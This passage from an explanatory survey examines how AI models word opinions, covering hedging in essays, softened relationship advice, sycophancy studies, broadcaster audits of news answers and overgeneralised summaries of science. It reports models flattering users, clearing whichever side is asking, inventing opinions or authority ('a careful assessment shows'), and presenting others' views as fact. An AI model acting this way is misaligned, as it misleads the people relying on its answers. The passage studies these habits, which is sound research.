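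The main phrases that mark opinion are spread across several categories. Jiang and Hyland count "in my opinion" as a hedge but "think" and "believe" as boosters. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), a study of errors caused by keyword lists, treats "I think" as a hedge that presents a whole sentence as personal opinion. These expressions are better considered together, since each can mark a claim as the writer's own view. The students used "think", "believe" and "in my opinion" 161 times in all, while GPT-4 used them 6 times and never wrote "in my opinion". This difference is much larger than the one in hedges, and it is easy to miss in the table.

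A text can contain many value judgments and still have a low count of attitude markers. The most common attitude marker in the students' essays was "even", and "cruel" doesn't appear among the frequent markers of either group, although fox hunting was one of the topics. Models may also differ from people in what they evaluate. According to *How AI and humans express comfort differently* (2026), GPT mainly used positive evaluations when comforting people, while Reddit users relied on critical moral judgment. "You did nothing wrong" and "he treated you terribly" are both value judgments, but a reader may take the first as simple reassurance.

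### When a model edits someone's opinion

When a model edits human writing, researchers can see which markers survive. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, gave four models the same instructions to polish 106 essays by Chinese university students about part-time jobs and smoking bans. The students had used 8.0 hedges and 9.3 boosters per 1,000 words. Gemini 1.5 roughly halved both rates. GPT-4o kept the rate of hedges almost the same, and DeepSeek V3.2 raised it slightly, to 8.7.

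All four models removed most uses of "we", "you" and "our", which fell from 17.2 per 1,000 words to between 1.9 and 4.6. These words mostly address the reader, so removing them doesn't necessarily hide an opinion. Liu and Zhu had also asked the models to meet the standards of elite academic writing, so the models were partly following instructions.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives more worrying examples from student essays about self-driving cars, which GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" when asked to edit only the grammar. Another student had written that both sides made valid points, but that the benefits were greater. In a general revision, GPT-5-mini wrote that "a careful assessment shows" that the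 benefits outweigh the risks.

The second change seems worse because "a careful assessment shows" makes a judgment sound like the result of a study that nobody carried out, while dropping "perhaps" only makes it sound more confident. Abdulhai and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often models make such changes.

Models can also remove opinions. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, so those without a strong view may have relied on it more. Still, model-assisted writing may have few opinion markers partly because it contains fewer opinions.

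### Newer models hesitate more

Most of these counts come from older models, and newer ones may not have the same shortage of hedges. Bakhshi (*Saying More Than They Know*, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 150 that people wrote before ChatGPT came out, half of them by experts. Bakhshi distinguishes "genuine" markers, which tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of likelihood, from "performed" hesitancy, which only sounds uncertain.

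| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

The models used genuine markers at a rate between those of the two human groups, but performed hesitancy twice as often as either group. They also left the question open at the end of 24% of their texts, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts. Bakhshi suggests that models may have picked up a habit of using phrases such as "remains an open question" even when the evidence isn't evenly balanced.

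These figures are hard to interpret because the models had instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", and the human authors had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the prompt probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have encouraged it. The model that labelled the markers may also have labelled them differently from people, and Bakhshi did not fully check its labels against human ones.

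Bakhshi's categories don't include self-mention, so the study doesn't show whether newer models write "in my view" more often than GPT-4 did. Extra hesitation doesn't replace such phrases, because readers can't tell from it whether the difficulty is about facts or values.

### Do hedges match a model's confidence?

Hedges are more useful if they reflect real doubt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan tested whether models' hedges do, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They checked whether each model used hedges consistently, even if it used them differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, readers could still learn to read the word that way.

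To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and checked how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

> confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ new answers)

Suppose a model writes "The bridge probably opened in 1932", and 3 out of 10 new answers give a different year. The model's confidence in that sentence is 0.7. The confidence for "probably" is the average confidence across all the sentences in which the model used that hedge.

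Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. For other sets, the errors were larger, at 0.12 to 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore misjudge it on another.

The models were also better at choosing when to hedge than at choosing which hedge to use. Different hedges from the same model often went with similar levels of confidence. The models' rankings of hedges by confidence were much less consistent from one set of questions to another when Liu and Cohan excluded "no hedge" as an option. The correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Telling the models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty made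 the confidence levels of different hedges even more similar.

The prompts told models to hedge when uncertain and to use at most one hedge per sentence, so the results may differ in ordinary conversation. The measure also captures only consistency, so a model can give the same wrong date ten times and score 1.

Readers couldn't use hedges to pick out a model's opinions even if every hedge matched the model's confidence. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested rarely changed their moral verdicts when asked again in the same format. By Liu and Cohan's measure, those models would be highly confident in most of their verdicts. A well-calibrated model would state such verdicts without a hedge, just as it states well-known facts.

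Calibration could make opinions harder to spot. If developers trained a model to write "I think" only when its answers varied, it would drop the phrase from its most consistent moral judgments, including those its readers deeply disagree about.

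## How do models word personal and moral advice?

When people ask about their own lives, models tend to hedge their recommendations but not their reassurance. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons with Reddit comments, where advice is unusually blunt. By contrast, an early system called Delphi stated every moral judgment without hedging.

### Delphi's verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation, and Delphi answered with a phrase such as "It's wrong" or "It's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It correctly predicted people's judgments of new situations from the same collection 92.8% of the time.

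Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what people would say about an act. But an answer like "It's rude" states a value judgment without attributing it to anyone, and the evidence behind it supports only a report, such as "most crowdworkers would call this rude". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that produces moral judgments for any situation is prescribing, whatever its makers call it. They also pointed out that Delphi's short answers covered several kinds of claim. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a health warning, and "you shouldn't" to a Mormon drinking coffee, which reflects a religious rule.

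Other verdicts were odd. In the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report that Delphi gave a favorable verdict on spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but labeled spending $15 billion wasteful. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days, and soon visitors had to accept terms. The disclaimer and terms warned people about the system as a whole, but each verdict was still stated without qualification.

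### Relationship advice from Reddit and from models

Today's assistants rarely answer like Delphi. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (April 2026), van Nuenen compared models' advice with comments on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum. The study covers 11,565 posts from October 2025 to January 2026. For each one, van Nuenen took the highest-voted substantial comment and gave the text of the post, without any instructions, to four inexpensive models: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. (The identifier listed for DeepSeek is that of an earlier V3 release.)

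The study sorts phrases into four levels by how far they permit the person to act:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit authorization | "You can leave." |
| Conditional authorization | "If he doesn't change, consider leaving." |
| Affirmation of values | "You deserve better." |
| Empathy and validation | "That sounds really hard." |

The first two levels count as action language and the last two as validation. This grouping doesn't separate advice from other claims, or opinion from fact. For example, "You deserve better" is a value judgment, though it doesn't tell the person to do anything.

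Three other measures are ratios based on word lists:

> certainty ratio = boosters ÷ (boosters + hedges)
>
> deontic modal ratio = deontic modals ÷ (deontic modals + epistemic modals)
>
> leave ratio = "leave" words ÷ ("leave" words + "stay" words)

The "leave" words include "break up", "divorce" and "run", and the "stay" words include "communicate", "forgive" and "couples therapy".

| | Top comments | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-4.1-nano | Ministral |
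|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action to validation | 5:1 | 0.4:1 | 0.3:1 | 0.2:1 | 0.2:1 |
| Certainty ratio | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Deontic modal ratio | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts with most agreement on leaving | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The low modal ratios fit Hart and colleagues' finding that models use fewer obligation verbs in advice. The ratios are stronger evidence in one respect, because long replies don't automatically lower a ratio the way they lower a rate per word. But the "epistemic" list includes "can", "could" and "might", which often express suggestions or permission in advice. A low ratio therefore mainly shows that the advice is soft, and is weak evidence that the models were uncertain about the facts.

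The contrast between 5:1 for people and about 1:4 for models should also be interpreted carefully, because most of it comes from sympathy. The models used phrases like "that sounds really hard" more than 100 times as often as the commenters did. A reply with five permissions and one expression of comfort has a ratio of 5:1. Adding 19 more expressions of comfort changes the ratio to 1:4, but the reply still gives five permissions.

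### The clearest cases

The table covers the 153 posts where at least 70% of the substantial comments used "leave" language. Many were about controlling partners or infidelity. Van Nuenen concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models will be, however clear the case is.

The numbers support the weaker conclusion that the models did respond to the difference between the cases, though their leave ratios were much lower to begin with. Those ratios were 40% to 70% higher on these posts than on all posts, compared with 50% higher for the top comments. The gap is wide partly because van Nuenen selected posts for their commenters' use of "leave" words, which pushes up the commenters' ratio more than the models'.

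Another result avoids this problem. All four models classified 891 of the posts as involving some kind of harm. On these posts, the leave ratio was 0.64 for the top comments and 0.39 for the models, a gap of 0.25. This is only slightly narrower than the average gap of 0.28 on all posts, which supports van Nuenen's main point that these models often recognise harm without telling the person to leave.

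Van Nuenen also asked the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. The gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave by 38%. DeepSeek wrote "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano still began with "I totally get where you're coming from". At least some of these models can therefore give blunter advice than they usually do.

The gap in permission grew by 77% in the same test. Permission may be especially hard to bring out by changing the prompt, but the word list could also explain the result. Its permission phrases are ones like "you can leave" and "you don't owe", with no plain commands, so it misses even advice as strong as "DUMP HER".

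The other lists produce similar errors. "Stay away from him" is counted as advice to stay, and "don't leave him yet" as advice to leave. These errors probably don't reverse the overall differences. Two people compared 50 pairs of replies, and when both saw a clear difference in certainty, advice to leave or therapeutic language, they almost always agreed on its direction. They didn't check the permission scale, so it is the least well-supported measure.

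### Hedged advice and flat reassurance

Despite these counts, the examples in the study suggest that models make many value judgments when they give advice, but about different things. One model replied, "It's completely understandable that you're feeling hurt, and your feelings are absolutely valid." This is an unhedged evaluation with two boosters, "completely" and "absolutely". "You deserve a partner who respects you" is also unhedged, and it implies a criticism of the partner without stating it.

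Models word their recommendations much more tentatively than human commenters do. In one online post, a woman described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model responding to the same post asked, "Have you tried having an open conversation about how his behavior makes you feel?"

This question suggests talking as a remedy, which assumes that the relationship is worth trying to repair and that talking might help. The first assumption is a value judgment and the second is a factual claim. A reader could easily miss the judgment, because the wording marks neither assumption and a question doesn't assert anything to dispute.

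"Valid" can also mean two things. It may mean that most people would feel hurt in the same situation, which a survey could test, or that the hurt is justified, which implies that somebody did something to warrant it. A partner who heard the reply would probably accept the first meaning but might well object to the second. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that such words usually express a judgment in models' moral verdicts.

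The evidence that models hedge recommendations but not evaluations comes from examples, because Van Nuenen did not count hedges separately in the two. Nobody seems to have measured how common the pattern is. The certainty ratio can't show the pattern, because "absolutely" in a reassuring sentence cancels out "perhaps" in a recommendation.

### Affirming both sides of a conflict

Sycophancy usually means excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, extend it to protecting a person's self-image, either by affirming it or by avoiding anything that would challenge it. They gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between March and September 2025. GPT-4o then checked the replies, and earlier replies from people, for three habits:

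| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 88% | 60% |

The second measure combines cautious wording with cautious content. The first version of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), measured them separately. Across eight models, 87% of replies used indirect language, compared with 20% of human replies. 53% of the models' replies suggested only ways to cope with the problem or think about it, compared with 17% of human replies.

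In one request from that version, the writer's boyfriend had started vaping and the writer no longer believed him. A person replied, "End it." GPT-4o offered "a few steps you might consider taking", starting with open communication. Without "you might consider", the reply would sound firmer but still wouldn't recommend ending the relationship. A low rate of "should" or "must" can therefore reflect either softer wording or different advice.

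Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models would support whoever was asking. They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the person who posted, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's perspective. Each model then had to say only whether the narrator was at fault:

> moral sycophancy = pairs in which the model clears both narrators ÷ all pairs

On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. Flattery may not explain every such answer, since a story told from the other side may leave out damaging details, and a model that thought nobody was at fault had no other way to express it. But these explanations are unlikely to account for all of Llama-3-8B's rate.

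A verdict of "not at fault" looks like a judgment about what happened. If the verdict depends on who tells the story, adding "in my view" wouldn't help the reader much, because there may be no consistent view behind it. The wording of longer replies can also favour the user more than the verdict does. Given paired accounts of the same conflict, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found both narrators not at fault in only 15% of pairs, but it validated both in 44% when it could answer freely.

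Training may reward these habits. Developers often train models on pairs of replies in which one is marked as preferred. In three collections of such pairs, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred replies to advice requests validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and that 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. The differences are small, but training on many such pairs could have a noticeable effect.

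### Stronger models and ordinary chats

The relationship study used inexpensive models, so stronger models might give more varied advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,280 situations from Reddit. Another model sorted the replies by how comforting they were and whether they helped the person face the situation and make their own decision. Between 91% and 99.8% of the models' replies were constructive reassurance, compared with 46% of the human replies. The other human replies included practical instructions, constructive challenges and plain cynicism. The models gave more constructive reassurance than people did whichever model judged the replies, though the size of the gap varied.

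Kumar and colleagues also compared versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from before and after its later training. The share of constructive reassurance rose from 27% to 74%. Later training seems to be the main source of the reassuring style, at least in this model. The result doesn't show whether later training also explains the model's use of "should" or "have to", and the earlier evidence on obligation verbs didn't include a before-and-after comparison.

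The finished model may also detect more than its replies show. Kumar and colleagues trained a probe on its activations from just before it replied. The probe identified 75% of the situations where the human reply suggested that a constructive challenge was right, but the model gave such a challenge in only 5% of them. This resembles van Nuenen's finding that models recognise harm without recommending action. But the probe's success doesn't show that the model had decided to hold back. A simpler probe that used only the words' initial representations was almost as accurate overall (60% against 65%).

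Many of these studies accessed models through an API, which lets software send text directly to a model. Most people use a chat website, where the developer may add instructions that affect the reply. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two channels for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study used 1,000 posts whose writers were at fault, according to Reddit users, and measured the same habits as Cheng and colleagues did.

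All four models gave indirect replies more often on their websites than through their APIs, with the largest difference, 31 percentage points, for Claude. ChatGPT also found neither side of a conflict at fault 24 points more often on its website, but DeepSeek did so in only 43% of conflicts on its website, compared with 82% through the API. API results can therefore overstate or understate how often ordinary users see such replies.

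Studies of single replies may miss how a model's advice changes during a conversation. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash with 2,400 requests for romantic advice. In follow-up replies, the models increasingly accepted users' premises and affirmed users' moral positions. The grammatical form of the request made no consistent difference.

### The case for caution

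Reddit sets a high bar for directness, but it's doubtful as a standard for good advice. Users of r/relationship_advice tend to upvote confident comments. Van Nuenen treats the forum as an extreme case that makes differences visible, and doesn't recommend that models copy it. Commenters hear one side of a story and can't check what it leaves out. They also don't know whether the person can afford to leave or has somewhere safe to go, and they rarely find out what happened next.

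Strong agreement among commenters doesn't remove these problems. Controlling behaviour was the subject of 28% of the 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving, but only 8% of all posts. Experienced commenters may be good at recognising such behaviour, but they may also agree because a post resembles many they have read before, even if the couple's situation is different.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike the forum's style when a model imitates it. Kumar and colleagues trained three versions of Olmo 3 7B on human replies from Reddit and other sources, then asked 178 people with experience of giving advice to rank the results. The raters put each imitation above the original model in only about a quarter of rankings, both for what the person seeking advice would want to hear and for what would help in the longer term. However, many of the imitations turned constructive challenges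 into cynicism, so the raters may have been rejecting bad imitations more than directness.

The models' style also seems less unusual when compared with that of professionals. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), 830 participants read replies to couple-therapy scenarios and generally rated ChatGPT's higher than therapists' on key principles of psychotherapy. Those principles may be a better standard than Reddit votes for judging advice to a couple who want to repair their relationship, but they may be less suitable for judging advice to someone in danger.

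Developers also worry about overconfidence. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations in March and April 2026, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking personal guidance. One example it gives is agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on difficult relationship conversations. The concern extends beyond wording, since *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophantic replies can make people less willing to take responsibility.

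"He is definitely gaslighting you" would raise a model's certainty score in van Nuenen's study but count against the model in Anthropic's. The two standards conflict less if the reply includes the conditions its judgment depends on. For example, a reply to someone who describes a partner's surveillance could be, "If he tracks your phone and stops you seeing friends, that is controlling, and I think you should plan a safe way to leave." The "if" shows which facts are uncertain, and "I think you should" marks the recommendation as advice without weakening it. The reply "your feelings are absolutely valid, and you might consider an open conversation" hedges only the advice. If "valid" means "justified", the reassurance also depends on the user's one-sided account.

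## Do assistants turn other people's opinions into facts?

Assistants sometimes present other people's opinions as facts. In mid-2025, journalists found serious confusion between opinion and fact in 6% of assistants' answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. A related problem is that models summarizing scientific papers often state a finding more broadly than the paper did, although there is less evidence that they turn findings into advice.

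### How a view loses its speaker

Czech Radio, one of the broadcasters in the study, asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does. Copilot replied that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. His view became a flat statement in three steps:

1. In the interview, the praise is Vondra's. Readers can see that a politician is giving his opinion.
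2. Copilot takes the praise because it is relevant to the question. The user didn't ask about Vondra, so a short answer seems complete without him.
3. Copilot writes a new sentence about NATO. Without "Vondra says", nothing shows that "best" is one man's judgment.

The EBU compared answers with their sources but didn't study how the models produced them, so this explanation of why Vondra's name disappeared is a guess.

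A fact-checker could easily miss the error, because the claim does appear in the source. A link to the interview doesn't help much, because it shows readers where Copilot found the claim but not whose view it is. Copilot also wrote that membership "is considered an effective defense", which hints that somebody holds this view without identifying them.

Assistants sometimes present an opinion as an opinion but attribute it to the wrong source. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argue that Viktor Orbán's reforms have undermined Hungary's democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, objected that it had not criticised Orbán. Readers can tell that this is an opinion, but they will wrongly conclude that SVT takes sides. The same answer called a Hungarian labour law a "slave law", in quotation marks, without attributing the phrase to anyone.

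An answer can also leave out what kind of text a claim came from. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity based part of its answer on a satirical column, stating that people who drive a Tesla to dinner with left-wing relatives may now meet with hostility. Readers needed to know that the column was satire, as well as who wrote it.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published alongside the study, lists 38 ways in which an answer can fail. Only three of them are directly about marking opinions, but others can also make a view look like an agreed fact:

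| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Opinion not marked as opinion | Copilot repeats Vondra's praise of NATO in its own voice |
| Opinion given to the wrong owner | Gemini counts SVT among Orbán's critics |
| Opinion added by the assistant | ChatGPT calls Donald Trump's methods for setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cites a broadcaster that used neither word |
| Important viewpoint left out | Copilot draws on a radio debate about China's exports but reports only one side |
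| Wrong type of source | Perplexity uses the satirical column about Tesla |

### What the journalists found

For the study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft and Perplexity didn't specify their models. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Among other things, they judged whether each answer was clear about "what is someone's opinion and what is fact". They rated a problem as significant if it materially affected that clarity, and as "some issues" if it didn't.

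| Opinion versus fact | Significant issues | Some issues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| Copilot | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini | 6.1% | 18.1% |
| Perplexity | 6.5% | 17.8% |
| All four | 6.5% | 17.5% |

The percentages come from the EBU's published counts, and the EBU rounds the total for significant issues to 6%. Journalists saw at least a minor problem in 24% of answers (the two columns combined). The assistants' results were similar, so the problem isn't specific to one company.

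News reports usually quote a much larger figure from the study, the 45% of answers that had a significant issue of any kind. Sourcing problems, such as missing links or links that didn't support the claim, affected 31% of answers. Inaccuracy affected 20% and missing context 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, but it was no worse than the other assistants at separating opinion from fact.

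The 6% figure also covers more than unmarked value judgments, because the EBU uses "opinion" for almost any view that somebody holds. One of its examples is Copilot's statement that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had refuted it. Copilot should have attributed the claim, but evidence can test it, so it is a factual claim. The share of answers that stated a value judgment as fact was therefore probably below 6%, unless journalists recorded many such cases under other headings, such as missing context.

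The choice of questions also affects the result. Some of the 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?", left little room for opinion. When asked whether Orbán is a dictator, assistants gave answers with a significant problem other than sourcing 40% of the time, compared with 9% when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU doesn't report opinion problems by question, but they were probably more common on disputed subjects.

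The study also counts answers, not opinions. A direct measure of lost attribution would be:

> loss rate = opinions that lost their speaker ÷ opinions taken from sources

The EBU counted faulty answers, so an answer that reports ten people's views and fails to attribute one of them would count the same as an answer that reports a single view without saying whose it is. Only 107 of the 176 answers with a significant opinion problem had one involving the broadcaster's own news content. The other 69 had problems with material from elsewhere or with unsourced claims.

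### Broadcasters as judges

The raters worked for the organisations whose news the assistants were summarising, so a journalist at Czech Radio, for example, could easily find the original interview and notice that Vondra's name was missing. But the raters' employers have a stake in the results. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work, and the study's foreword calls on policymakers to consider action.

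The share of answers with a significant opinion problem ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers in each language, so some of this variation is chance. The rest could reflect differences in the assistants' command of each language or in how strict the journalists were. The EBU gave all the journalists the same training material and examples. Each broadcaster also rechecked the ratings of "significant", which should have removed false alarms but wouldn't have caught problems that the journalists missed. The EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

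The prompts may also have affected how answers attributed claims. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. Gemini often credited claims to the broadcaster with phrases such as "according to", even when it linked to someone else's article or gave no link. Without the instruction, it might have credited fewer opinions to broadcasters. The instruction is less likely to have caused errors like Copilot's, where the answer omits the speaker.

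The BBC ran a similar test on its own in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. The share of BBC answers with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% in that test (about 43 of 362) to 3% in the later 2025 study (about 7 of 237). A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, other things changed between the two rounds. The BBC had used paid versions of three of the assistants in the earlier test, and the later questions were less likely to be about developing stories. The EBU also mentions small differences in method and definitions. The assistants probably improved, but it is hard to know by how much.

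Most of these systems have changed again since then, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 45% figure from 2025. The same article cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

### Opinions that assistants add

A summary can also add opinions that were not in the source. The EBU calls this editorialization and counted it only where readers might attribute the added opinion to the broadcaster. Journalists found significant cases in 6% of answers that used or mentioned a broadcaster's content (141 of 2,221). The rate was 11% for Gemini, 7% for Perplexity, and 3% to 4% for ChatGPT and Copilot.

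For example, Perplexity described Trump's tariff formula as "politically motivated", though neither of the articles it cited from the German broadcaster ZDF did so. This error is harder to trace than an omitted speaker because nobody in the cited articles holds the view, whereas readers can find Vondra in the source for Copilot's claim about NATO.

Whether some of the other examples count as editorialization depends on how strictly a newsroom defines impartiality. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because "positive" expresses values. It does, but few readers would take it as a statement of fact. The German broadcaster ARD objected to Gemini's statement that slowing climate change requires a drastic and rapid reduction of emissions to zero. That is mainly a factual claim about how to achieve a goal, and climate scientists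 could say whether it is too strong. A count of editorialization based on such cases partly measures how far an answer departs from a public broadcaster's style.

### When one study's result becomes a general truth

Scientific papers use wording that limits a claim in much the same way as "Vondra says" does. "Patients who took the drug had fewer attacks" reports what happened to certain people, whereas "the drug prevents attacks" is a claim about everyone. To find out how often models make this kind of change, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broader conclusion:

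| Kind | Narrower version | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "75% of the children in the study liked sweets" | "Children like sweets" |
| Present tense | "The treatment reduced pain" | "The treatment reduces pain" |
| Action-guiding | "Patients with OCD benefit from the therapy" | "The therapy should be recommended for patients with OCD" |

Only action-guiding conclusions turn a factual claim into a normative one. Generic and present-tense conclusions are still factual claims, but they cover more people or a longer period. These two kinds overlap, because Peters and Chin-Yee define generics as being in the present tense.

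The texts were 200 abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded whether each text contained at least one broader conclusion. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which were summaries by models, and agreed well with the first two (kappas from 0.79 to 0.95).

These are the shares with a broader conclusion for 100 medical abstracts and the newer models' summaries of them, from March 2025:

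| | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse in every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the instruction may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They also suggest training may favour broad, confident answers because raters prefer them.

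The most striking figure in the paper is that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the originals to contain a broader conclusion. This is a ratio of odds, not of shares:

> odds = share with a broader conclusion ÷ share without one

For the original abstracts, the odds are 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. For Llama's summaries after a plain request, they are 89 ÷ 11, or about 8.1, which is 32 times as high. The paper's figure of 39 comes from a statistical model that also accounts for differences such as the prompt. The share itself was only about four and a half times as high, which is a large increase, but "39 times as likely" makes it sound much larger.

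Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals, and recommend Claude for summarising science. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 40% is twice the rate in the originals and almost identical to ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which they count as a significant difference.

These results show little sign that models turn findings into advice. Peters and Chin-Yee give separate figures for recommendations only for the older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. Those models added a recommendation in 0.5% to 5% of summaries and removed one about as often, in 2% to 5%, depending on the model and the prompt.

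Some of the additions were also mild. In one abstract, the researchers wrote that their results supported "the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients, which is already close to a recommendation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". The addition was clearer when another abstract mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators" without specifying them, and Claude 2 wrote that communicators should consider more formal designs. That advice assumes that the benefits outweigh any drawbacks, a value judgment that the abstract didn't state.

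Many of the broader summaries still attribute their claims. One paper reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote, "The study concluded that bariatric surgery is associated" with fewer such cancers. Readers can see that the claim comes from a study, but it is slightly broader than the study's actual conclusion. This resembles Gemini's mistake about SVT more than Copilot's about NATO.

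People also overstate research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broader conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The models might have compared better with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate than the experts did.

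A broader claim can still be correct, since doctors use the results of trials to treat patients who weren't in them. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text had drawn each broader conclusion, not whether the evidence justified it. This is a fair standard for a summary, but it doesn't show how many of the summaries were false.

### Partisan sources behind neutral answers

Several news audits in 2026 examined accuracy, bias and choice of sources, but their published results include little about whether answers marked opinions as opinions. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Like the EBU's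 45%, the 90% figure combines several faults, so an answer could fail without confusing opinion and fact.

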